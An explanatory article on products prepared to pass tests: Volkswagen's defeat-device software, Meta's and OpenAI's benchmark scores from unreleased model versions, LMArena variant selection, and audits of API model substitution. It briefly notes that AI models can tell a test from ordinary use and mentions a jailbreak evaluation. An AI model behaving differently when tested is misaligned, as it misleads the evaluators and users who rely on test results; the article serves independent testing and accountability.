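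The project was studying suspected cases, so six models out of 24 is not an estimate of how common circumvention is among all appliances. The environmental group ECOS, which led the selection, does describe the method as semi-random. Oeko-Institut estimates that circumvention could reduce CO2 savings by around 200,000 tonnes a year if manufacturers used these methods very widely, but the tests did not show such wide use.

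ANTICSS also defined circumvention more broadly than the law does, because manufacturers can exploit a weak test without software that detects when a product is being tested. The official test for split air conditioners, which have separate indoor and outdoor units, differs from normal use. The laboratory has to fix the compressor at frequencies specified by the manufacturer, whereas in a home it runs without those settings. PROSAFE found considerable differences between performance in the test and in real use. A manufacturer that supplies the settings is following the test rules, and the air conditioner does not need to detect the test because laboratory staff apply the settings. Buying the air conditioner anonymously would make no difference, since the laboratory would still have to use the manufacturer's settings, and only a different test method would bring the result closer to what owners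 get.

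## Volkswagen's diesel cars: when the product on sale recognises the test

According to the EPA, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software designed to cheat on official emissions tests. A car bought anonymously would still have passed the official test, because the software was in the cars sold to the public. The first strong evidence of the cheating came from researchers who measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads rather than in a laboratory. European law now bans refrigerators that cheat on tests in the same way.

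### What the software did

The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides, which damage health and help form smog. The American limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre. Before selling a model, a manufacturer had to send the EPA results from the official test, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. The main schedule lasts 31 minutes, covers 17.8 kilometres and never exceeds 91 km/h. A car's software can easily distinguish the test from real driving, because the speeds follow a known pattern and nobody turns the steering wheel.

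DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) describes an algorithm that detected the official test and switched to a calibration meant only for testing. A calibration is the set of instructions the car's computer follows to run the engine and treat the exhaust. During the test, the exhaust treatment worked well enough to meet the emissions limit, but on the road the car used a different calibration that made the treatment less effective.

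Volkswagen used two kinds of exhaust treatment, and both add to a car's running costs. A lean NOx trap stores nitrogen oxides in a catalyst, which the engine has to clear regularly by burning extra fuel. Selective catalytic reduction breaks the gases down with a urea solution that needs refilling. Using either system less saves fuel or urea solution. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* says that software that recognises the test is meant to save fuel.

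Emissions controls may legally work differently in different conditions. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, American law requires a manufacturer to describe and justify any feature that adjusts the emissions controls in response to something it senses, such as temperature or speed. The feature is an illegal "defeat device" if it weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. High emissions on the road are therefore not enough to prove cheating.

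### Three cars on Californian roads

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on certain road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE, to find out how diesels did in the United States, where limits were stricter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall that the ICCT specified the cars by technology, asking for two with urea systems and one with a trap.

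*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identifies its three test vehicles only as A, B and C, without naming a manufacturer. The researchers rented A and C from different agencies and got B from a private owner. The vehicles had covered between 4,700 and 15,300 miles, and a scan of their computers found no fault codes.

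The team fitted the cars with portable instruments that measured the exhaust on the road, then drove them on up to five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. When they repeated a route, they changed drivers so that the result would not depend on one person's driving style. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), also put cars A and B through the official test in its own laboratory. The table gives the measured averages as multiples of the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

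| Test | Car A (trap) | Car B (urea) | Car C (urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The study's summary gives rounder ranges of 15 to 35 times the limit for car A and 5 to 20 times for car B. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

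### Ruling out other explanations

The same two cars, A and B, passed in the laboratory and failed badly on the road, so how the team had obtained them could not explain the difference. They also ran on the same batch of fuel in both places. But road and laboratory conditions differ in many ways, some of which could raise emissions without cheating.

The portable instruments were accurate enough. When CARB tested car B on rollers, they gave a reading about 5% lower than the laboratory equipment. The cars were 150 to 180 kilograms heavier on the road than the laboratory test assumed, because they carried the instruments and two people, but 10% more weight can hardly multiply emissions by 20. Starting temperature should have lowered emissions on the road, because the team began every trip with a warm engine, whereas the official test includes a cold start, when exhaust treatment works poorly.

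Harder driving, though a more plausible explanation, doesn't account for car B's results. CARB also tested the car on a faster official schedule with the same average speed as the Los Angeles highway route, 78 km/h, and about twice as much acceleration. Car B emitted about 3% of the limit on this schedule and eight times the limit on the highway, more than 200 times as much. Car A exceeded the limit by 58% on the fast schedule, but still emitted far less than it did on the road.

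Diesel cars also occasionally burn soot out of their exhaust filters, which can raise nitrogen oxide emissions. This happened during one of car A's two highway runs, which also took place in rush-hour traffic, and emissions nearly doubled. In the other run, car A still emitted more than nine times the limit.

Car C stayed fairly close to the limit on three of its four routes, which suggests a diesel could be reasonably clean on those roads. The car emitted almost ten times the limit on the fourth route, in the mountains, but nobody in the study accused its maker of anything.

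Thompson and colleagues did not accuse Volkswagen either. They suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less urea so that its tank needed filling less often. They took the laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B were working as intended, which was correct in the sense that the software was doing what Volkswagen had designed it to do.

### Why more cars would not have helped

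Suppose a share *p* of the cars has a cheat or fault, and a test reveals it in an affected car with probability *d*. A tester who picks *k* cars independently will find it with probability

$$1-(1-pd)^k$$

Every car in Volkswagen's affected models had software that lowered emissions during tests (*p* = 1), so a tester needed to buy only one, but the official test had almost no chance of detecting it (*d* was close to zero). Buying a hundred of the cars and running the same test would hardly have helped. The same problem arises with AI models that can tell a test from ordinary use.

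The US EPA was already borrowing cars from their owners, but according to Thompson and colleagues, the rules for checking cars in use relied on the same kind of roller test. No rule required passenger cars to meet the emissions limits on the road.

Getting the cars independently was still useful, because if Volkswagen had lent them and known about the road trips, it could have loaded different software first. But the road test exposed the problem, and it would probably have done so even with a car from a press fleet if Volkswagen had expected only an ordinary loan.

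The team also needed to test the cars in varied driving conditions. They drove car B almost 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions over the highway driving averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, however, it met the limit. A tester whose only road test was a steady drive on a level motorway might have concluded that the car was clean.

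Money was not a great obstacle. The ICCT's award was about $69,000, less than Denison thinks it would cost him each year to buy his own televisions. CAFEE had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options. It already had a laboratory and experienced staff, so a magazine starting from nothing would have needed more.

### From the study to the notice of violation

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet, two months before the final report came out. Regulators then had to find out why the cars polluted so much. In a presentation, CAFEE (2019) said that the ICCT started the work, the university investigated and CARB "carried the torch", and that serendipity played a major role.

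CARB and EPA had powers that the researchers lacked. A manufacturer needs a certificate from EPA to sell a car in the United States, and EPA does not certify cars with defeat devices. Volkswagen could dispute a university's measurements indefinitely, but it needed the regulators' approval for each new model year.

Volkswagen admitted the deception to the regulators on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from the California Air Resources Board (2015). On 18 September, EPA issued a notice of violation, a formal allegation that the company had broken the Clean Air Act. The notice covered 2.0-litre cars from model years 2009 to 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution. EPA issued a second notice on 2 November for models with a 3.0-litre engine.

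In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*). The plea established that the cheating was intentional, which the road measurements alone could not have proved.

A week after the first notice, EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices, and CARB added screening tests to the standard schedules. Such tests work best if manufacturers don't know the details in advance. This secrecy conflicts with the usual wish for published methods that a company's own laboratory can repeat, which German industry wants from Stiftung Warentest. A regulator can do both by publishing the official test and adding others that vary.

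### What Europe changed

In the European Union, regulators had approved new models based on tests of vehicles that the manufacturer supplied. The manufacturer could therefore prepare the car for the test, and it also knew exactly how the laboratory would test it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) addressed the first gap by requiring checks on cars already on the market. Each country must test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 new ones registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five, according to a European Parliament summary. Authorities must take account of complaints and of results from recognised outside testers, so enforcement could formally draw on a study like West Virginia's.

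Testing one vehicle in 40,000 is a reasonable rate for finding software that is in every car of a model. At that rate, the United States would have run about 15 tests on Volkswagen's 590,000 diesels. The cars would probably have passed all 15 on the official schedule, but the first test on a varied road route might have revealed the problem. In practice, fewer than 15 would have been exhaust tests, because the minimum also counts checks of other parts of the vehicle.

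Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority planned to inspect 70 vehicles a year in the medium term and 200 in the long term, according to the car industry association VDA. Seventy is the minimum for a country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year.

Road tests, which became part of approval, deal with the second gap. Europe had begun work on them before the scandal. By October 2014, when ICCT (2014) published results from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval rules. However, the Council of the EU cites software that deceives tests as a reason for the wider reform of approval and market surveillance.

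Recent checks have found few violations. Romania's national vehicle authority, RAR (2025), put three cars of one family through the laboratory and road tests, and all three passed. The Joint Research Centre, which tests cars for the Commission, found no failures in the standard laboratory and road tests it ran in 2023, but one vehicle failed a durability test (Joint Research Centre, *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles*, 2024).

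These results are much better than those from the Californian roads, and cars probably have become cleaner. But manufacturers now know the conditions of the standard road test too, and can design for them. When the Joint Research Centre tested one diesel at high altitude, the car switched off exhaust gas recirculation, which normally limits nitrogen oxides, and its emissions of them were relatively high. Some petrol cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy load, when the engine burns extra fuel. Manufacturers say this is needed to protect the engine.

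National authorities had checked these strategies and, in principle, approved them, so the cars were not breaking the rules as Volkswagen's had, although people who live beside a mountain road breathe the same exhaust whether or not it is permitted. Whether such an exception is justified depends on how much protection the engine needs, and a tester cannot judge that from emissions measurements alone. The authority has to examine the manufacturer's technical explanation, even if it chose the car itself.

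## Llama 4 and o3: AI models tested in versions the public did not get

Volkswagen put its cheating software into every car of the affected diesel models. An AI developer can get a flattering result more simply, by having one version of a model tested and releasing another under the same name. In 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3 each had a published score that came from a version the public did not get. Neither company hid the difference the way Volkswagen hid its software, but people who chose either model by that score got a different version from the one tested.

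### How LMArena ranks models

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, is a website where anyone can type in a question and get answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from their results against one another. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, explain that each model *i* gets a positive strength π<sub>i</sub>, and that it beats model *j* with probability

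$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

A win against a strong model therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common. LMArena publishes the strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, while a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 10-point lead about 51%.

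Users don't see the models' names before voting, so a famous brand has no advantage, but users may favor long, cheerful and neatly formatted answers.

### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and let anyone download its weights. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta got this score with "an experimental chat version", which LMArena listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that, according to Meta's fine print, the company had optimised this version "for conversationality" and had not released it.

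LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version came fifth in LMArena's separate ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Presentation therefore explains part of its success, but it ranked high even after that adjustment.

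LMArena also promised to test the version that people could download, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). By 12 April that version ranked 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it was behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in use, because the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little.

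LMArena said it had not expected Meta to interpret its policy as it did, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. The model's second place had impressed Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, but he told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

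Meta did mention the experimental version in the same sentence of the announcement as the score. But in that sentence Meta also claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick, and supported the claim with the score of a model that nobody could download.

Some people also suspected Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions used in benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied it and said users saw uneven quality because services were still setting the model up. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

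If LeCun is right, the problem went beyond LMArena, and Meta published a set of scores that no single model could achieve. Chris Harris accused Ferrari of something similar when he said it supplied one car for acceleration tests and another for the track. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was broadly critical of Meta, so his account alone doesn't establish how many benchmarks were affected.

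### o3 before and after its release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering and tends to do better with more computing power. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested both the announced and the released versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that were easy for people but hard for AI models at the time.

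OpenAI gave ARC Prize access to a preview version of o3 and specified two computing budgets. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview made six attempts at each puzzle on the smaller budget and 1,024 on the larger. ARC Prize later estimated that this cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while a person could be paid about $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the results for the released model.

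| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 88% |
| Release, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Release, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Release, April 2025 | High reasoning | No reliable score |

At the high setting, the released model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, and those were probably the easier ones, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. At the medium setting, it left seven puzzles unanswered, and solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

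ARC Prize used the same kind of puzzles both times, so the drop came from the model, the amount of computing or both. OpenAI confirmed that both had changed. The release was a different model that could handle images and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the release on them directly. It also told ARC Prize that the preview's level of computing was not available in the released product.

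Using 172 times as much computing raised the preview's score by 12 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. If the same trend held at lower budgets, OpenAI would have had to cut the smaller of the preview's two computing budgets about 20,000-fold to bring its score down to 53%. That suggests the change of model mattered too.

It is only a hint because the preview used about 56,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt at both budgets. The larger budget went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning, whereas the release's settings control how long the model reasons. Shortening the reasoning may hurt performance more than reducing the number of attempts. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to run both versions with the same budget, and only OpenAI could supply the preview.

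### The score on FrontierMath

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. BusinessGhana reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 could solve over 25% of the problems "in aggressive test-time compute settings", when every model on the market solved less than 2%. The released model scored around 10% in Epoch AI's own test, published on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025).

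This time the tests differed in more than the model and the budget. OpenAI ran the first test itself, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems for the second. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's suggestion that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that organises a model's work on a problem.

But as Dataconomy (2025) points out, the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The preview had apparently scored from about 10% to over 25%, depending on how OpenAI ran it. The computing budget and scaffold could therefore explain the whole gap on FrontierMath, though probably not the one on ARC-AGI-1. Chen mentioned the settings, but a customer who remembered only "25%" would have expected a model more than twice as good at these problems as the one on sale.

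OpenAI also had an unusually close relationship with the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see the problems and solutions except for a set that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI admitted that it had not been clear enough about this. However, it had kept the right to test any model and publish the results, and it used that right to publish a score well below OpenAI's.

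### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta tested many versions of Llama 4 on LMArena before the release. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random contests from the site and counted the unreleased models each company was testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. A company could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the one it liked. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and also submits models to LMArena, as they acknowledge.

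The best-of-*n* formula for golden samples can be used to estimate roughly how much such a choice raises a score. If the measured scores of 27 variants vary independently along a bell curve, the highest is expected to be 2.0 standard deviations above their average. The size of a standard deviation in points depends on the luck of the voting and the real differences between the variants.

Entering the same model twice isolates the effect of luck on its score. Singh and colleagues did this with Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, and the two identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was ordinary noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that enters several copies and keeps the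 highest score is selecting for luck.

For a model that has had *N* votes against equally strong opponents, without ties, the standard deviation due to luck is approximately

$$\sigma \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This comes to 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score, on average, about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, or 13 after 3,000. LMArena similarly estimates about 11 points for the best of 50 after 3,000 votes.

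Real differences between variants can add more to the winner's score. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes, the winner's expected score is 46 points above the average variant's, with 35 points from real differences and 11 from luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, the two variants scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them, though some of that gap was noise.

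The study's simulation is less helpful. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary in the same paper, testing 10 variants raises it by about 100. By the formula, the first result implies a standard deviation of 27 points and the second implies 65, so they can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objected that the choice of variance was arbitrary, and the size of the effect does depend almost entirely on it.

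LMArena also argued that the purpose of a benchmark is to find the best variant. This is a good argument if the company releases the winning variant, because users get the real improvement and new votes gradually correct the part of the score that was due to luck. The argument fails when a company publishes one variant's score and releases another, as Meta did.

It is unknown how much selection helped the experimental Maverick. Meta has not said whether it was the best of the 27 variants. The variants were probably not independent, since Meta could use the votes on earlier ones to improve later ones. Its emoticons and long answers suggest that deliberate tuning mattered more than luck in the votes.

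### Who gets the voters' questions

A developer that tests many models on LMArena also learns what the site's users ask, because it receives every question its models answer through its own API. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. This was partly because LMArena showed some companies' models far more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, whereas the start-up Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%.

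These questions are useful because some of them recur. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To see how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of LMArena data, then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from the site.

| Share of LMArena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on a general knowledge test |
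|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data made the model much better at answering LMArena's questions but did not improve its general knowledge. LMArena replied that an AI model had judged these answers, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The objection is reasonable, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between this test and the site's rankings. Carmakers that know the conditions of an emissions test can similarly design cars to do well under those conditions.

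LMArena also disputed the claim of favouritism. It said that every company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine of Cohere's own unreleased models in 2025. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% in the study's own figures when open-weight and fully open-source models are counted together. OpenAI and Google did get more data, but perhaps only because they had more of the leading models, which LMArena admits showing more often to please its users.

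### How far "golden sample" fits

Like a golden sample, the experimental Maverick was prepared to do better in the test than the product people could get. But Meta could have given everyone the best of its 27 variants, because a model's weights can be copied exactly. A graphics-card maker that sends reviewers the best of 27 cards can't sell everyone a card that good, because the other 26 came out of the factory worse.

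All copies of one model version are identical, so a tester gains nothing by downloading ten copies of Maverick. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B got different scores because different people voted on different answers.

Among the earlier cases, Maverick most resembles the red Pontiac GTO, which had an engine that buyers of the model couldn't order. Meta at least mentioned its special version at the time, whereas Wangers kept the GTO's engine secret for 35 years. The o3 preview was more like preproduction hardware, since OpenAI was still working on the product when ARC Prize tested it. Its computing budget also resembled the faster default mode on MSI's review cards, except that MSI's customers could switch that mode on themselves, while OpenAI's customers could not buy the preview's budget.

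### What the leaderboards changed

When ARC Prize published the preview's results, it began requiring a measure of efficiency alongside every score, starting with the cost per puzzle. A reader who sees $4,560 per puzzle next to a score of 88% can tell that an ordinary customer will not get that result. When OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize added a notice to its December article saying that the released version was not the one it had tested.

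In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place. The September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* restricts the leaderboard to models that people can download or use through a public API or service. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, which removes the benefit of a lucky early score.

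By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, had added a rule that would have applied to Maverick. A company can publish a score shortly before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ, or if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score.

Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Arena still shares those scores only with the company, lets it withdraw a variant during testing, and sets no fixed limit. This matters less now that released models need new votes, but companies that test many variants still collect more of the users' questions.

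Someone also has to check the promise that the tested and public models are identical, which is easier when anyone can download the weights than when the model stays on the developer's servers. Even identical weights can produce different answers, because Arena lets the company choose the system prompt for the test. A company could instruct its model to write the long, friendly answers that voters like, and customers who use the same model through the API without those instructions would get plainer answers.

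## Testing AI models through the public API

An evaluator can avoid testing unreleased versions, like those behind the scores of Llama 4 and o3, by opening an account, paying the listed price and sending the model questions like any other customer. The answers then come from the product as sold, with the provider's usual filters and settings. But unlike a product bought in a shop, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider receives every question. The provider can therefore change the model during a test, and may be able to work out who is testing it.

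### What a paying customer can measure

Artificial Analysis compares AI models and the services that host them. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the company measures the speed of each service every six hours. It counts a server error or a timeout as a speed of zero, so a fast service that often fails gets a lower result.

Artificial Analysis also tests how well models do knowledge work, coding and science. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company retries a question up to 30 times if the API fails, and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted. But if every API that offers a proprietary model blocks a question, the model may lose the points. This is reasonable in a test of the product as sold, since a customer wouldn't get an answer either.

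Epoch AI uses each API's default temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and leaves the system prompt empty. For its own tests, it reports only models it can run itself. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributed the difference to settings. The gap is smaller for newer models, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs.

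A paying customer can also find out what a task costs, which the price list alone doesn't show. The cost depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes:

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{new}}T_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{cached}}T_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}$$

Each *T* is the number of tokens, and each *p* the price per token, for new input, input the provider has stored from an earlier request, or output. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* averages this cost over all the company's tasks.

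The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared two models this way. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. A task with 20,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost 7 cents on DeepSeek's model and 6 cents on OpenAI's. If OpenAI's model needed 15,000 output tokens to reach the same answer, its cost would rise to just over 8 cents. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than OpenAI's.

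Customers can also record refusals, but they have to vary their questions. CAISI found the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. With a closed model, a customer sees only the combined effect of the model and the provider's filters. Testing the model without its safeguards requires the developer's cooperation.

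### Open weights as a purchase

A tester who downloads a model's weights is more independent of the developer than one who uses an API account. The developer doesn't see the questions and can't change or take back the downloaded copy. Another laboratory can download the same file years later and repeat the test on an identical sample, which isn't possible with a physical product such as a television.

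NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using vendors' APIs. That can only be true of the open-weight models, because the comparison also included GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic have not released.

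When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, which tries to make a model ignore its rules, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Part of this gap could come from filters, since an API may include filters that downloaded weights lack. But the result still shows how DeepSeek's model behaves for someone who downloads it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, it noted that people who host open weights themselves can get around the safeguards anyway.

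In 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based processors with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, then reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check its set-up. This check would catch a serious mistake but not a small one, because chance alone gives a single run a standard error of about two percentage points for a model that gets about 90% of the test's 198 questions right.

Obtaining the sample independently does not settle which tests to run, and in this evaluation the choice of tests accounted for most of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

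CAISI isn't a neutral party either. In the 2025 announcement, the US Commerce Secretary used its results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's best answer is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results.

Testing the weights also reveals little about the many companies that host open models and sell access to them. Artificial Analysis (2026) compares these services with a reference copy that it runs from the official weights. On a test of using software tools, some services running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. With GLM-5.2, some services cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst scored no more than half the reference score on a science test. Most services running DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored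 slightly above it. A customer who chose gpt-oss-120b because of its published score could therefore get much worse results from a service that offers the model under the same name.

### Comparing an API with a reference copy

A customer can check which model an API is running by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. A language model picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. If the provider alters the weights, some answers become more common and others rarer, even when the average benchmark score hardly changes.

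The auditor sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the API, several times each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The auditor averages this over pairs of answers to the same prompt and calculates

$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{AA} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RA}$$

The three averages cover pairs of answers from the reference copy, pairs from the API, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. If both sources run the same model, the averages should be about equal and *D* close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree in 60 positions on average, two API answers also agree in 60, but mixed pairs agree in only 55. Then *D* is 60 + 60 − 2 × 55 = 10. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value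 of 10 or more, the two sources probably differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, its median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. The changes included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing, and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It always detected when one model replaced another, except with closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

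In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights Meta had released: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The test accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine and had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected across all 31 services. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

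A difference doesn't prove that the service was worse or that the company meant to deceive. The size of the difference was only moderately related to how much accuracy changed on a coding test. Still, some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

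Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the four companies whose services all passed, and the paper discloses this. The paper's software is public, so others can repeat the audit. They would need to, because the 2024 results are weak evidence of what these companies serve now.

The test needs a reference that the auditor trusts, but only the developer and its partners have the weights of a closed model. A customer can still compare an API's answers with its earlier ones to see whether the model has changed, or compare a reseller's answers with the official API's. Neither comparison can show that the official API was serving the advertised model in the first place.

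### Later audits of model substitution

Resellers have a strong motive to cheat, because they can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) describes a check for differences at the boundary of what a model knows. In a field study of six reselling platforms, answers from 7 of 28 services were inconsistent with the official API, mostly for expensive proprietary models. *KBF* presents these mismatches as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of fraud.

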